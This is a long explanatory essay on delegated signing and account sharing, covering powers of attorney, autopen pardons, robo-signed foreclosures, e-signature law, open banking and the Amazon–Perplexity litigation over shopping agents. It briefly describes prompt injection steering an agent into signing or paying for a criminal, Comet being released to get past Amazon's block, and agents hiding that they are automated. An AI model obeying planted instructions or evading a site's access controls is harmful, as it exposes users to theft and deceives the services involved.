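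Several American states allow marriage by proxy, mainly for soldiers posted abroad. Montana lets both partners be absent if one of them is in the armed forces or lives in the state. The absent soldier has already chosen whom to marry, so the proxy only speaks the words and can't pick someone else. An agent that signs a petition Marta has chosen is in much the same position, but one that chooses petitions for her makes a kind of choice that a Montana proxy isn't allowed to make.

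### Abuse

Theft by human attorneys is hard to measure because the people they act for have often lost the ability to notice or complain. Denzil Lush, then the senior judge of the Court of Protection, estimated in the 1990s that financial abuse occurred in 10 to 15% of cases involving a registered enduring power, the predecessor of the lasting power. His estimate was an impression, not based on a sample. It could be too high, because judges mostly see the cases that go wrong, or too low, because some abuse never reaches a court. After he retired, Lush said he would never sign a lasting power himself.

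*Under the Radar* (2011), a study in New York State, shows how much financial exploitation of older people may stay hidden from agencies. Its researchers telephoned 4,156 residents aged 60 or over and compared their answers with agencies' case files. About 41 in every 1,000 reported major financial exploitation in the previous year, about 44 times the rate in the agencies' files. The figures cover exploitation by relatives and strangers, with or without a power of attorney, so they don't give a rate of abuse by people holding a power of attorney. They also leave out people too ill or confused to take a phone call, who are the most exposed.

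Some people with power of attorney evidently steal despite their duties of loyalty and record-keeping, and despite the risk of losing their homes or going to prison. Someone who hijacks an AI agent can also steal through it, even though the agent itself has no inheritance to gain. A principal who has stopped checking the account will be slow to notice.

### Logging in as yourself for someone else

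Many people who help a parent online skip the paperwork and use the parent's password. In the Netherlands, they can get authorisation instead. Citizens log in to public services with DigiD, a personal government login, and a related service, DigiD Machtigen ("authorise"), records who may act for whom. If Ilse lived there, she could authorise Marta for one named service, such as her income tax return, and give her a code to activate the authorisation. Marta would then log in with her own DigiD and choose to act for her mother. The tax office would know that Marta was acting and that the return was Ilse's, and Ilse could withdraw the authorisation without changing her password.

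The British authorities have put part of the lasting power of attorney online in a similar way. An attorney can create an access code and give it to a bank, which uses it to check whether the registered power is still in force. Ilse then no longer depends on having told every bank about a revocation.

The EU plans to include representation in its digital identity wallets. The 2024 regulation that created the wallets allows their identity data to identify a person who represents another person or a company. It also requires member states to make facts such as "powers and mandates" electronically verifiable, so a wallet could hold verified proof that Marta acts for Ilse. In all these systems, the representative is a human with her own identity.

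They also depend on knowing who both people are. The tax office can match Marta to Ilse because it has both their names, but a forum that knows Ilse only by a per-service pseudonym has no name to look up. A register for personhood credentials would have to record that the holder of this pseudonym has authorised this agent, without linking the pseudonym to Ilse.

### Can a program be an agent in law?

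American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under the Restatement, only a person can be a principal or an agent, and a person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties, including companies and governments. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes its commentary that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an ...". A program, like a dog, is treated as an instrumentality of whoever uses it. According to one article that the Restatement relies on, this is because a machine owes no duties, has no will or interests of its own, and cannot be sued.

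The commentary limits this to programs "at present", and Powell argues that the qualification now matters. The drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions, while newer systems handle situations nobody planned for. Powell would recognise such systems as persons for the purposes of agency law. That would answer the objection about will better than the one about lawsuits, since a program with no property can't pay damages. To address this, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "A-corp" in *How to Count AIs*, a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its acts would have to carry its digital certificate.

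No legislature has adopted the A-corp, and courts so far have held whoever deployed the software responsible for what it does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

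Under the Restatement, Marta's agent has no authority in the strict sense. It is a tool, and the purchases it makes are hers. Much of the law of attorneys is still useful as a guide to what to build. Desai and Riedl treat the law as a specification of harms to avoid and look for software that prevents them. A shop's server can refuse a €250 payment outright, whereas a human attorney can exceed her authority and face the consequences later. Software can also implement written scope, separate consent for the riskiest acts, a ban on appointing substitutes, revocation that third parties can look up, a record of transactions and a signature that names both parties. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that would give a service several of these safeguards.

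Loyalty is harder to build. Kolt (2026) lists it among the problems that AI agents raise for agency law, along with their discretion and what they may know that their principals don't. Desai and Riedl find nothing equivalent to it in current computer science and want developers to train for it. *AI Agents are not ready* explains why that may be difficult. The law treats each delegation to a human representative as a relationship between two parties, but an AI agent's behaviour also depends on the companies that train it, host it and supply its tools. If Marta used her power of attorney to steer Ilse's savings into a shop of her own, a court would know who had been disloyal. If Marta's agent keeps choosing one marketplace over a cheaper one, the cause might be her instructions, its training or a commercial deal she has never heard of.

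## When does a signature made by someone or something else count as yours?

When Marta signs for her mother under a power of attorney, she writes both names so the bank can see who signed. Many signatures don't show that, such as when a secretary stamps the boss's name on a letter or an AI agent logged in as Marta clicks "I agree".

A signature can bind the signer, as a tenant's signature on a lease makes her owe the rent. It can also attest that the signer has looked at something and found it to be so, as a doctor's signature does on a death certificate. A tenant who asks someone else to sign the lease for her still owes the rent. But if the doctor asks someone else to sign the certificate and never sees the body, the certificate looks the same but isn't evidence that the doctor confirmed the death.

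### The president's pen

The US Constitution requires a president who approves a bill to sign it. In 2005 the White House asked Justice Department lawyers whether an aide could put the president's signature on a bill for him, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature. Their opinion, *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2005), concluded that an aide could.

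The lawyers argued from what "sign" meant when the framers wrote the Constitution. In 1701 an English court held that a man could orally authorise someone to endorse a bill of exchange in his name, and that this was the same as endorsing it himself. American courts followed the rule. In 1908 Missouri's highest court accepted that the mayor of Kansas City had signed an ordinance when his secretary wrote his name on it in front of him, under a charter worded much like the Constitution. Barack Obama became the first president to use the method on a bill in 2011, while he was in France.

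The president can have someone else sign for him, but he must make the decision himself. An attorney general wrote in 1855 that approving a bill was a personal act, like a senator's vote. Older cases often required the principal to be present so that he could see what the other person did in his name. Under the 2005 opinion, a specific instruction can replace his presence. In 1954, for instance, the department had suggested that the president sign a single memorandum naming a group of new US marshals, after which a machine could sign each marshal's commission.

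The Office of Legal Counsel also quotes advice from 1917 that distinguishes binding from attesting. The Farm Loan Commissioner had to sign a certificate on every federal farm loan bond. The acting attorney general let the government's printers engrave the commissioner's signature, so long as it was his "own conscious and deliberate act". But the commissioner still had to satisfy himself, before the bonds went out, that the certificate was true.

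### The autopen dispute

In March 2025 President Trump declared that Joe Biden's pardons for members of the congressional committee on the January 6 attack were void because an autopen had signed them. Kimberly Wehle, a law professor, expected him to lose in court. "There's no magic in the mechanism of a pardon," she said in Axios' *Trump says autopen use makes Biden's pardons for Jan. 6 panel "VOID"* (2025). Sherman and Jacobson (2025), in *Are Biden pardons 'void' because he used an autopen?*, rated Trump's claim false and noted that government lawyers had rejected the need for a handwritten signature as early as 1929.

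A better argument was that Biden had not made the decisions. In June 2025 Trump ordered an investigation in a memo where he raised doubts about "the degree of Biden's awareness" of acts in his name, as quoted in CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*. If aides had issued a pardon without Biden's knowledge, the 2005 reasoning would not support it. Biden called the accusations false. He told The New York Times that July that he had made every clemency decision, although for large groups he had approved the criteria and left his staff to work out who met them. That is a harder case than the marshals, whom the 1954 memorandum would have listed by name. People who give an agent standing instructions do what Biden described, approving a rule and leaving the agent to find the cases that fit.

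On November 28, 2025, Trump declared every document that Biden had signed by autopen "terminated", and on December 2 he told recipients of such pardons that they had "no Legal effect", according to *What's Next After Trump Voids Biden Autopen Orders?* (Lucas, 2025). Such a declaration does little by itself, because the government would still have to arrest or prosecute a pardon holder, who could then rely on the pardon in court. PolitiFact cites an 1869 federal ruling that nobody can revoke a complete pardon.

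The criminal inquiry seems to have gone nowhere. In March 2026 a source told CBS News that prosecutors had closed it because they never found a legal basis for a case, but a senior Justice Department official told CNN's Rabinowitz and Reid that it was still open and that prosecutors were asking whether aides had used the autopen for anything Biden had not authorised. *Trump Says He 'Respects' Biden's Anthony Fauci Pardon* (Bryant, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Trump in July about Biden's pardon of the former health official Anthony Fauci, he brought up the autopen again but said "I respect that". *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) describes emails that came out in August, which show Justice Department officials struggling with the more ordinary problem of interpreting and correcting clemency grants that had bypassed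 the office that normally vets them.

### Contracts that nobody read

American law on electronic signatures is even more relaxed about who or what does the signing. It comes from two statutes, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted UETA. Under both statutes, a court can't reject a signature just because it is electronic, and clicking "I agree" can be a signature if the person means it as one.

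Under UETA, an electronic signature belongs to a person "if it was the act of the person". The drafters' comments give three examples that all pass:

- She types her own name on an emailed order.
- Her employee types it, with her authority.
- Her computer sends the order with her name on it, because she programmed it to reorder when stock runs low.

The other side can prove in any way that the act was Marta's, including by showing how reliable the security procedure was. The use of her password or cryptographic key is therefore strong evidence, but she can rebut it by showing that a thief had the key. A court would presumably treat a personhood proof made from her secret the same way.

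The drafters also provided for "electronic agents", programs that start or answer transactions "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can make a contract even if no human knew about it. A contract normally needs people who intend to make it, and the drafters said that intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. They foresaw programs that would learn from experience and write their own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

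Under E-SIGN (U.S. Code, 2004), a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent made it, "so long as the action of any such electronic agent is legally attributable" to the person it would bind. This provision leaves open whose contract it is.

Suppose Marta lives in a state that has adopted UETA. Her agent, logged in as her, paid €250 for the bicycle, although her limit was €200. UETA's drafters call an electronic agent a tool, and say that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. Marta could reply that the computer in their example orders within limits its owner set, while her agent exceeded her limit. The marketplace probably still has the better argument, since she chose the tool. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* likewise reads the statute as suggesting that consumers' purchases through AI agents can be valid.

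Marta also loses a protection by using an agent. If she types 10 instead of 1 while ordering from a shop's program, and the program gives her no chance to correct it, UETA lets her undo the order. She must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The rule covers only mistakes that an individual makes, so if her agent orders 10 instead of 1, any relief has to come from the general law of mistake.

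The same drafters were much stricter where the law requires someone to check a signature in person. They allowed electronic notarisation, but wrote in their comments that the notary must still be in the room with the signer and check the signer's identity. Most states have since allowed notarisation by video link. E-SIGN does not cover wills, most court documents or notices of foreclosure on a family's main home. Even so, there were serious problems a few years later with foreclosure documents signed in ink on paper.

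### Ten thousand documents a month

In about half of American states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home. It can win without a trial if the facts are not in dispute, and it usually establishes them with an affidavit, a written statement under oath. An employee swears that they have personal knowledge of the loan records, that the borrower owes a stated amount, and often that the attached copies of the loan papers are true. The employee signs in front of a notary, who certifies the signing. After house prices collapsed in 2007, foreclosure cases piled up, and mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, set up departments to produce affidavits in bulk.

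The press used the term "robo-signers" for employees who signed mortgage documents in bulk without reviewing them. Jeffrey Stephan, who ran a document-signing team at GMAC Mortgage in Pennsylvania, said in depositions in 2009 and 2010 that he signed up to 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute throughout the working day. He did not check that the exhibits were attached, and no notary watched him sign. Xee Moua of Wells Fargo testified that she signed up to 500 a day in no more than two hours, or at most about 14 seconds each, and checked only that her name and title were right. Beth Cottrell, a supervisor at Chase, said that she and seven colleagues together signed about 18,000 affidavits a month without personally reviewing the loan files.

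A foreclosure case in rural Maine discredited Stephan's practice. Nicolle Bradbury had stopped paying her mortgage, and her volunteer lawyer, Thomas Cox, took Stephan's deposition. In September 2010 the judge set aside the ruling that the lender had won with Stephan's affidavit, found that GMAC had submitted the affidavit in bad faith, and ordered the company to pay Bradbury's legal costs. Maine's highest court agreed the next year and called the practice reprehensible, but did not hold anyone in contempt.

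The problem was national by the autumn of 2010, when GMAC, Chase and Bank of America suspended foreclosures in many states and the attorneys general of all 50 states opened a joint investigation. In April 2011 federal bank regulators ordered 14 servicers to correct their procedures and hire outside consultants to review past foreclosures.

In February 2012 five servicers (Ally, which owned GMAC, Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo) agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. About $20 billion was relief for borrowers, such as smaller loan balances, and $5 billion was cash, from which people who had lost their homes received about $1,480 each. The servicers also promised that employees would sign affidavits only based on personal knowledge. In January 2013 regulators ended most of the outside reviews, which had been slow and expensive,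 and ten servicers agreed to an $8.5 billion settlement instead, including $3.3 billion in direct payments.

DocX prepared mortgage documents for lenders, and its founder, Lorraine Brown, had temporary workers sign the names of employees who had authority to sign. The name of one real employee, Linda Green, appeared in many different handwritings. If the documents had only needed to bind someone, the English ruling of 1701 might have allowed other people to write Green's name with her permission. But notaries had falsely certified that Green appeared before them and signed. Brown admitted to a scheme that covered more than a million documents, and a judge sentenced her to five years in prison.

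The banks maintained that their mistakes were mostly technical, since the borrowers had nearly always missed payments. That may well be right, and nobody doubted that the banks stood behind the affidavits and were bound by them. But courts had agreed to skip the trial on the understanding that somebody at the bank had checked the file. When nobody had, a borrower whose file was wrong got neither a trial nor a check.

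### Sole control of a signing key

EU law tries to tie an electronic signature to its signer by regulating who controls the signing key. Under the 2014 eIDAS regulation on electronic identification and signatures, an "advanced" signature must identify the signatory, reveal any later change to the document, and come from signing data that the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, use "under his sole control". A "qualified" signature also requires a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, and it has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature.

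An earlier directive, from 1999, required a means of signing that the signatory could keep under his sole control. That suited a smart card in a wallet better than a remote signing service, where the provider keeps the key on hardware in a data centre and the customer signs from a phone. The 2014 text put more emphasis on control over the key's use than on keeping the key, and its preamble expressly lets a signatory entrust the signing device to a third party.

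European technical standards then described how this could work. For a qualified signature, the customer proves who she is with two factors, such as a password and her phone. Her approval produces a code that ties together her identity, her key and a hash of the document. The hash is a short string computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a word. The hardware uses the key only to sign the matching document. The provider's staff look after the key but can't sign with it.

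eIDAS has no provision on AI agents, so whether one could hold the key depends on this wording. If Marta's agent drafts a contract, her phone shows it to her and she approves it, the signature is under her control and the agent has only done the typing. She can also approve ten contracts at once, because the code can cover ten hashes. But she can't approve "any bicycle under €200" this way. That contract doesn't exist yet, so it has no hash.

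For that she would have to give the agent her password and second factor as well. The provider's hardware signs only the document she approved, but the agent chooses what to sign, so it is a weak argument that she keeps sole control because both are her tools. The agent may also run on another company's servers, and someone who plants instructions on a web page it reads might get it to sign for them. The argument is more plausible if the agent runs on her own computer, but it would still be choosing the documents.

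A signature that fell short of the standard wouldn't free Marta from the purchase. EU courts can't reject a signature as evidence merely because it is electronic or not a qualified one, so the seller could still rely on it, though it wouldn't automatically be equivalent to a handwritten one. Companies have an easier option that private individuals lack, an electronic "seal" that shows where a document came from. For an advanced seal, eIDAS requires only control, not sole control, so a company's server can seal invoices overnight without supervision.

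### Binding, counting and looking

Services use personhood proofs for purposes similar to those of signatures, though the two are not the same. Marta's agent can present her proof when a service uses it to count her, as in ticket sales, or to hold her accountable, as on a forum that can suspend her pseudonym. This works because neither purpose requires her to be at the keyboard.

An agent's signature is not enough when the proof is meant to show that a person checked something. Suppose matplotlib, the charting library, asked contributors to attach a personhood proof to the statement "I have read and tested this code". An agent with access to the credential could attach it to every submission. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, could still block the pseudonym if the code turned out to be bad, so the contributor would be accountable. But he asked for the statement to avoid reading code that nobody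 else had read, and the proof would no longer show that anyone had. A marketplace that labels listings "checked by a person" has the same problem.

Asking for a fingerprint each time would not entirely solve the problem. Stephan and Moua were real people with authority to sign, and they signed by hand, so they would have passed the check on every document. Their pace exposed them, and it came out only because lawyers questioned them under oath. The foreclosure courts saw the affidavits one case at a time, but a service with per-service pseudonyms can see that one person has vouched for 500 listings in two hours.

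## What happened when people shared their accounts?

People shared their logins with each other and with ordinary software long before they could share them with AI agents. The account providers spent years trying to stop them, with mixed success.

### Couples, carers and hospital wards

In a 2013 survey of 2,252 American adults, the Pew Research Center found that 67% of internet users in a marriage or committed relationship had shared the password to at least one online account with their partner. In an October 2019 Pew survey, 75% of respondents with a partner had given that partner the password to their phone, 62% to an email account and 42% to a social media account.

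People also share accounts when the rules forbid it. *Password Sharing* (Singh, Cabraal and colleagues, 2007) studied how 108 people in Australia managed their banking. Couples shared bank passwords because one of them did the household's finances, and because refusing would have looked like distrust. In remote Indigenous communities with no branch nearby, giving someone else your card and PIN could be the only way to get cash. Some people with disabilities had to tell a carer or shop assistant their PIN.

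Even when there is an approved alternative to sharing an account, the staff who should recommend it sometimes don't. Many American hospitals let a patient's relative see the patient's online records through a "proxy account" with its own login. In a study published in 2020, researchers led by Celine Latulipe telephoned hospitals in 102 health systems, posing as relatives. About two-thirds offered proxy accounts for adult patients, but staff at nearly half endorsed sharing the patient's password.

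Hospital staff share logins. Hassidim and colleagues (2017) surveyed 299 doctors, nurses and students, and 73.6% said they had used a colleague's password to get into medical records, including all 45 residents. Interns and students often had no account of their own, or had an account that didn't let them do what their supervisors had told them to do.

*Normal and Easy* (Song, Faklaris and colleagues, 2019) reports two surveys of account sharing in workplaces. Teams treated sharing as the ordinary way to run something together, such as a company's social media page, but respondents complained that they couldn't tell which colleague had done what. Obada-Obieh and colleagues (2020) interviewed 25 people who had recently stopped sharing an account. The interviewees described the effort of working out who still had access and the discomfort of shutting someone out.

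The rates are self-reported, and the smaller studies didn't use representative samples, so the exact figures matter less than the reasons for sharing. People shared because they trusted the other person and because the approved way was slow, unknown to them or missing. Giving a password to an agent that asks for it offers the same convenience, and the person it acts for may have even less reason to feel awkward about sharing.

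### Netflix puts a price on sharing

In March 2017 Netflix's Twitter account posted "Love is sharing a password." By April 2022 the company was more concerned about sharing, estimating that 222 million households paid for Netflix and more than 100 million others used someone else's account, including over 30 million in the US and Canada. It lost 200,000 subscribers in the first quarter of that year, which it blamed partly on leaving Russia, and nearly a million more in the second.

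Netflix responded by limiting each account to one household, which it identifies from internet addresses, device IDs and account activity. It tested the policy in Chile, Costa Rica and Peru, then extended it to four more countries in February 2023 and to the US and about a hundred others that May. A borrower in another household can start a subscription and transfer the old profile, with its viewing history, or the account holder can pay to add an extra member. At launch in the US, an extra member cost $7.99 a month, while a separate subscription with advertisements cost $6.99.

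The research firm Antenna counted an average of about 73,000 new US sign-ups a day in the days after the announcement, roughly double the average of the previous 60 days. Worldwide, Netflix added 8.9 million subscribers in 2022, 29.5 million in 2023 and 41 million in 2024, when it reached 301.6 million. Some of that growth came from live sport and the cheaper plan with advertisements, which began in November 2022, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

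Some people who had borrowed a Netflix password stopped watching instead of becoming customers. The research firm Kantar estimated that Netflix lost more than a million users in Spain in the first three months of 2023, most of whom had been using someone else's password. Because those people had never paid, Netflix lost little revenue.

Netflix counted households, so it didn't need to know who was watching. It sold borrowers something close to what they already had. It also controlled the whole service, so a borrower it locked out had to find another account to keep watching.

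### Apps that logged in as the customer

Mint, a budgeting app launched in 2007, showed all of a person's accounts on one screen. To do that, it needed her usernames and passwords. With her consent, software from a specialist company, known as an aggregator, impersonated her to log in to each bank and copied the figures from the page, a method called screen scraping.

Banks objected that they couldn't tell an app from a thief, that the software burdened their servers, and that a password gave an app access to the whole account when it needed only the balance. They also had a commercial reason to keep customers' data away from competitors. In late 2015 several large American banks blocked or slowed the aggregators, and customers complained that their apps had stopped working. The following spring, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, warned shareholders that a customer who gave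 out her passcode might have to bear the loss if a rogue employee of an aggregator used it to steal.

Blocking alone didn't give customers another way to use the apps. In January 2017 JPMorgan and Intuit, which then owned Mint, agreed on a replacement that other large banks also adopted. Suppose Marta has an account at one of these banks and wants to connect a budgeting app:

1. The app sends her to the bank's own website or app, where she logs in. The budgeting app never sees her password.
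2. The bank asks which accounts and what information she wants to share.
3. The bank gives the app a token, a string of characters that works only for that app and only for what she chose.
4. The app presents the token whenever it requests her data.

The bank can now tell the app from Marta, and she can cancel its access without changing her password. Granting access this way takes most people about as long as typing a password into the app, which is probably why they accepted it so readily. But the method has spread slowly in the US, which the Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* attributes partly to a lack of standardisation. Apps have kept scraping data from banks that offer them no interface.

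This history is also a reason to be cautious about login screens. Customers sued Plaid, the best-known aggregator, alleging that its login pages imitated their banks' pages, so they didn't realise they were giving their passwords to another company. Plaid denied wrongdoing and paid $58 million to settle.

### Who pays when the borrower goes too far

In the US, Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts, limits what a customer can lose to a thief. If she reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft, she loses at most $50. If she reports it later, the limit is $500. If she leaves unauthorized transfers unreported for 60 days after the bank statement that shows them, there is no limit on what she can lose to transfers after that. These rules apply even if she was careless, for example by writing her PIN on her card.

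Under Regulation E, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave her card or password to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary applies this even to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave. A password obtained by fraud or robbery doesn't count as one she gave them.

Suppose Marta gives her brother her bank password so he can pay a $90 water bill, and he sends $900 to a friend. The bank doesn't have to refund any of it, so she has to recover the money from him. If a stranger had stolen the password and sent the same amount, she would have lost at most $50, provided she reported it in time.

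If an AI agent makes the $900 payment, the answer is less clear. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the agent isn't a person to whom she gave her password. A bank could argue that she gave it to the company that runs the agent, or that a payment by her own software is her payment. She would bear the loss under either argument. She would have a better case if the agent had obeyed instructions that a criminal planted on a web page, because she never gave the criminal any permission.

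In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose up to €50 if someone steals her card or credentials, and the full amount if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. If she paid through a licensed payment app, she still claims the refund from her bank, which recovers the money from the app's provider if the provider was at fault. She therefore doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake, which matters even more when an agent uses several companies' tools.

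### Open banking in 2026

The EU made access for apps a legal right. Its second payment services directive, from 2015, requires banks to let licensed providers reach a customer's payment account with the customer's consent. Since September 2019 those providers have also had to identify themselves to the bank, so they can no longer scrape accounts while appearing to be the customer. For a provider to keep reading account data, the customer must authenticate again at least every 180 days, which works much like an occasional presence check. In November 2025, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed on a regulation that would replace much of the directive and would give customers a dashboard to see and withdraw permissions. The regulation has a transition period, so the directive still governed payments in 2026.

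American customers have no comparable right that anyone enforces. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, finalised a rule that would have required banks to share a customer's data with an app at her request, free of charge and without the app using her password. Banks sued, and a year later a federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule (*Order Granting Injunction*, 2025). The bureau had already begun to reconsider it, according to its *Personal financial data rights* page.

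The first compliance deadline, April 1, 2026, therefore passed with a rule "that exists on paper, but not in practice", according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026). The appeals court had paused the case two days earlier. The banks had asked for the pause because the bureau had conceded that its rule was unlawful and was writing another, according to Orrick's *Sixth Circuit pauses appeals challenging CFPB's open banking rule pending rulemaking* (2026). In early August, the Trump administration was reviewing a new proposal, Berry (2026) reported in *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*. The proposal would lift the ban on banks charging apps for access, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026).

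For now, American banks and apps negotiate the terms of data access between themselves. JPMorgan said in November 2025 that it had signed agreements that include fees and cover more than 95% of the data requests it received from aggregators. If the fees make tokens expensive, small apps will have a reason to go back to asking users for their passwords.

### Couriers who rent an account

In Britain, couriers for Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat are mostly self-employed and may send a substitute. For years the courier was responsible for checking that the substitute was allowed to work in the country. Account holders began to rent out their logins by the week, often through Facebook groups, to people who couldn't register themselves, including migrants without permission to work and teenagers under 18. In 2023 a Home Office minister said that two in five riders stopped in random checks were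 working illegally.

Banning substitutes would have been a simple remedy, but it might have weakened Deliveroo's legal position. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that its riders had no right to compulsory union recognition under European human rights law, largely because they were so free to send substitutes. Deliveroo continued to allow substitutes, and in 2024 it began registering them and checking their right to work. The other two companies promised similar checks. After a meeting with ministers in June 2025, all three agreed to use more face checks, in which the app compares a selfie with the registered photograph.

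The results are hard to interpret. In a week of enforcement in July 2025, over a year after Deliveroo began registering substitutes, the Home Office stopped 1,780 people and arrested 280, or 16%. That share is lower than the earlier two in five, but it doesn't establish an improvement, because officers chose where to look and an arrest isn't a finding of illegal work. The figures also don't show how many of those people were using someone else's account.

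Face checks don't always stop account sharing. An account holder who lives nearby, or who can log in on a second phone, can take the selfie and let someone else make the deliveries. London's transport regulator found in 2019 that a change to Uber's systems had let unauthorised drivers put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carry passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Face checks can also lock out the real account holder. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, lost his Uber Eats account in 2021 after the software failed to recognise him. He brought a discrimination claim, which Uber settled in 2024.

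Registered substitutes probably did reduce informal lending among riders who could pass the checks, since a rider whose cousin has the right to work can register the cousin. Registration didn't help the people who most needed a rented account, because they couldn't register. Netflix could offer every borrower a subscription, and a bank can offer a token to any honest app, but the law required delivery companies to refuse some borrowers. For those riders, stricter checks mainly made lending riskier and harder to see. Renting out personhood credentials would have the same problem, since some buyers will already have one and want a second.

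### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Banks and apps eventually reached an agreement, but American courts have had to decide what happens when a site refuses and the user still wants the software to act for her. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually called *Power Ventures* after the company Vachani ran, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the user's permission was not enough.

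Power.com let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends. If a Facebook user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power created an event, photo or status on her profile, which often sent messages to her friends. Facebook told Power by letter to stop and blocked its internet address. Power switched addresses and continued. In total, more than 60,000 promotional emails went out.

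Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law that applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization". The court held that Power had not broken the law at first, because users had arguably let Power in, much as someone lets a friend use her email account. After the letter, Power needed Facebook's consent as well as the users'. The judges compared this to a man who borrows a friend's key to her safe deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun. Once the bank throws him out, his friend's permission doesn't entitle him to return.

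The court also limited how sites could use this ruling. Breaking a site's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, and neither does getting around a blocked address, since the person may never learn why the site blocked her. Power lost because it had received an explicit letter and its executives' emails showed that they understood it. In the end it owed almost $80,000, according to Proskauer, and a permanent injunction barred it from Facebook.

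### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop for its user, including in her Amazon account. Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves and wanted Comet's assistant out of its store. It put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. On October 31, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop "covertly" entering the store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later.

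Amazon said that Comet disguised automated activity as human browsing. It relied on *Power Ventures* because, like Facebook in that case, it had sent a letter and set up a block. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025), Perplexity replied that customers' credentials stayed on their own devices. Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its income from advertising and upselling.

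According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the trial judge sided with Amazon in March 2026, finding "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the CFAA. She ordered the company to keep its agents out of Amazon and destroy the data they had collected. The appeals court suspended her order within about a week.

On August 4 the appeals court that had decided *Power Ventures* set the order aside. The three judges looked closely at how Comet works. According to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR), the browser runs on the user's own computer and fetches Amazon's pages. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

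The judges therefore held that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the assistant is a tool, not a person, however advanced it may be. Because the CFAA is also a criminal statute, the judges resolved doubts against liability, and they worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals. The claim under California's similar law failed for the same reason.

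Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling weakened site owners' power to set terms for what it called "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). The court left its decision in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The August ruling concerned only a preliminary order, so the case continues, and the judges said they were not creating a general legal regime for AI agents. An agent that connects to Amazon from its maker's servers would look more like Power.com, and WSGR advises developers to avoid such direct connections. A legal rule that discourages them favours agents that work from the user's own browser, where a site has the most trouble telling the agent from the user.

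The judges also noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. This moves some of the risk to the user. In comments accompanying *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He sees a problem with either answer. If contracts can bar any software a site dislikes, people may break rules they have never read, but sites also have good reasons to refuse some visitors.

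Amazon has since turned to contract law. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. Amazon may be able to revive the hacking claims if it can show that the court misunderstood how Comet works.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that customers who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them. Meta had also declined a request to remove Amazon from the service.

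Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which needs a restaurant's agreement before it can take orders on its behalf. Amazon wants agents to operate openly and to accept a shop's refusal. Shops can more easily keep out agents that identify themselves, so developers have little reason to make their agents do so unless shops admit at least some of them.

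## Will people rent out their personhood?

Renting out a personhood credential means letting another party use it for a fee. The person renting it out wants only the fee, whereas when Marta's agent shops as Marta, the shop at least has a customer who wants what the agent buys.

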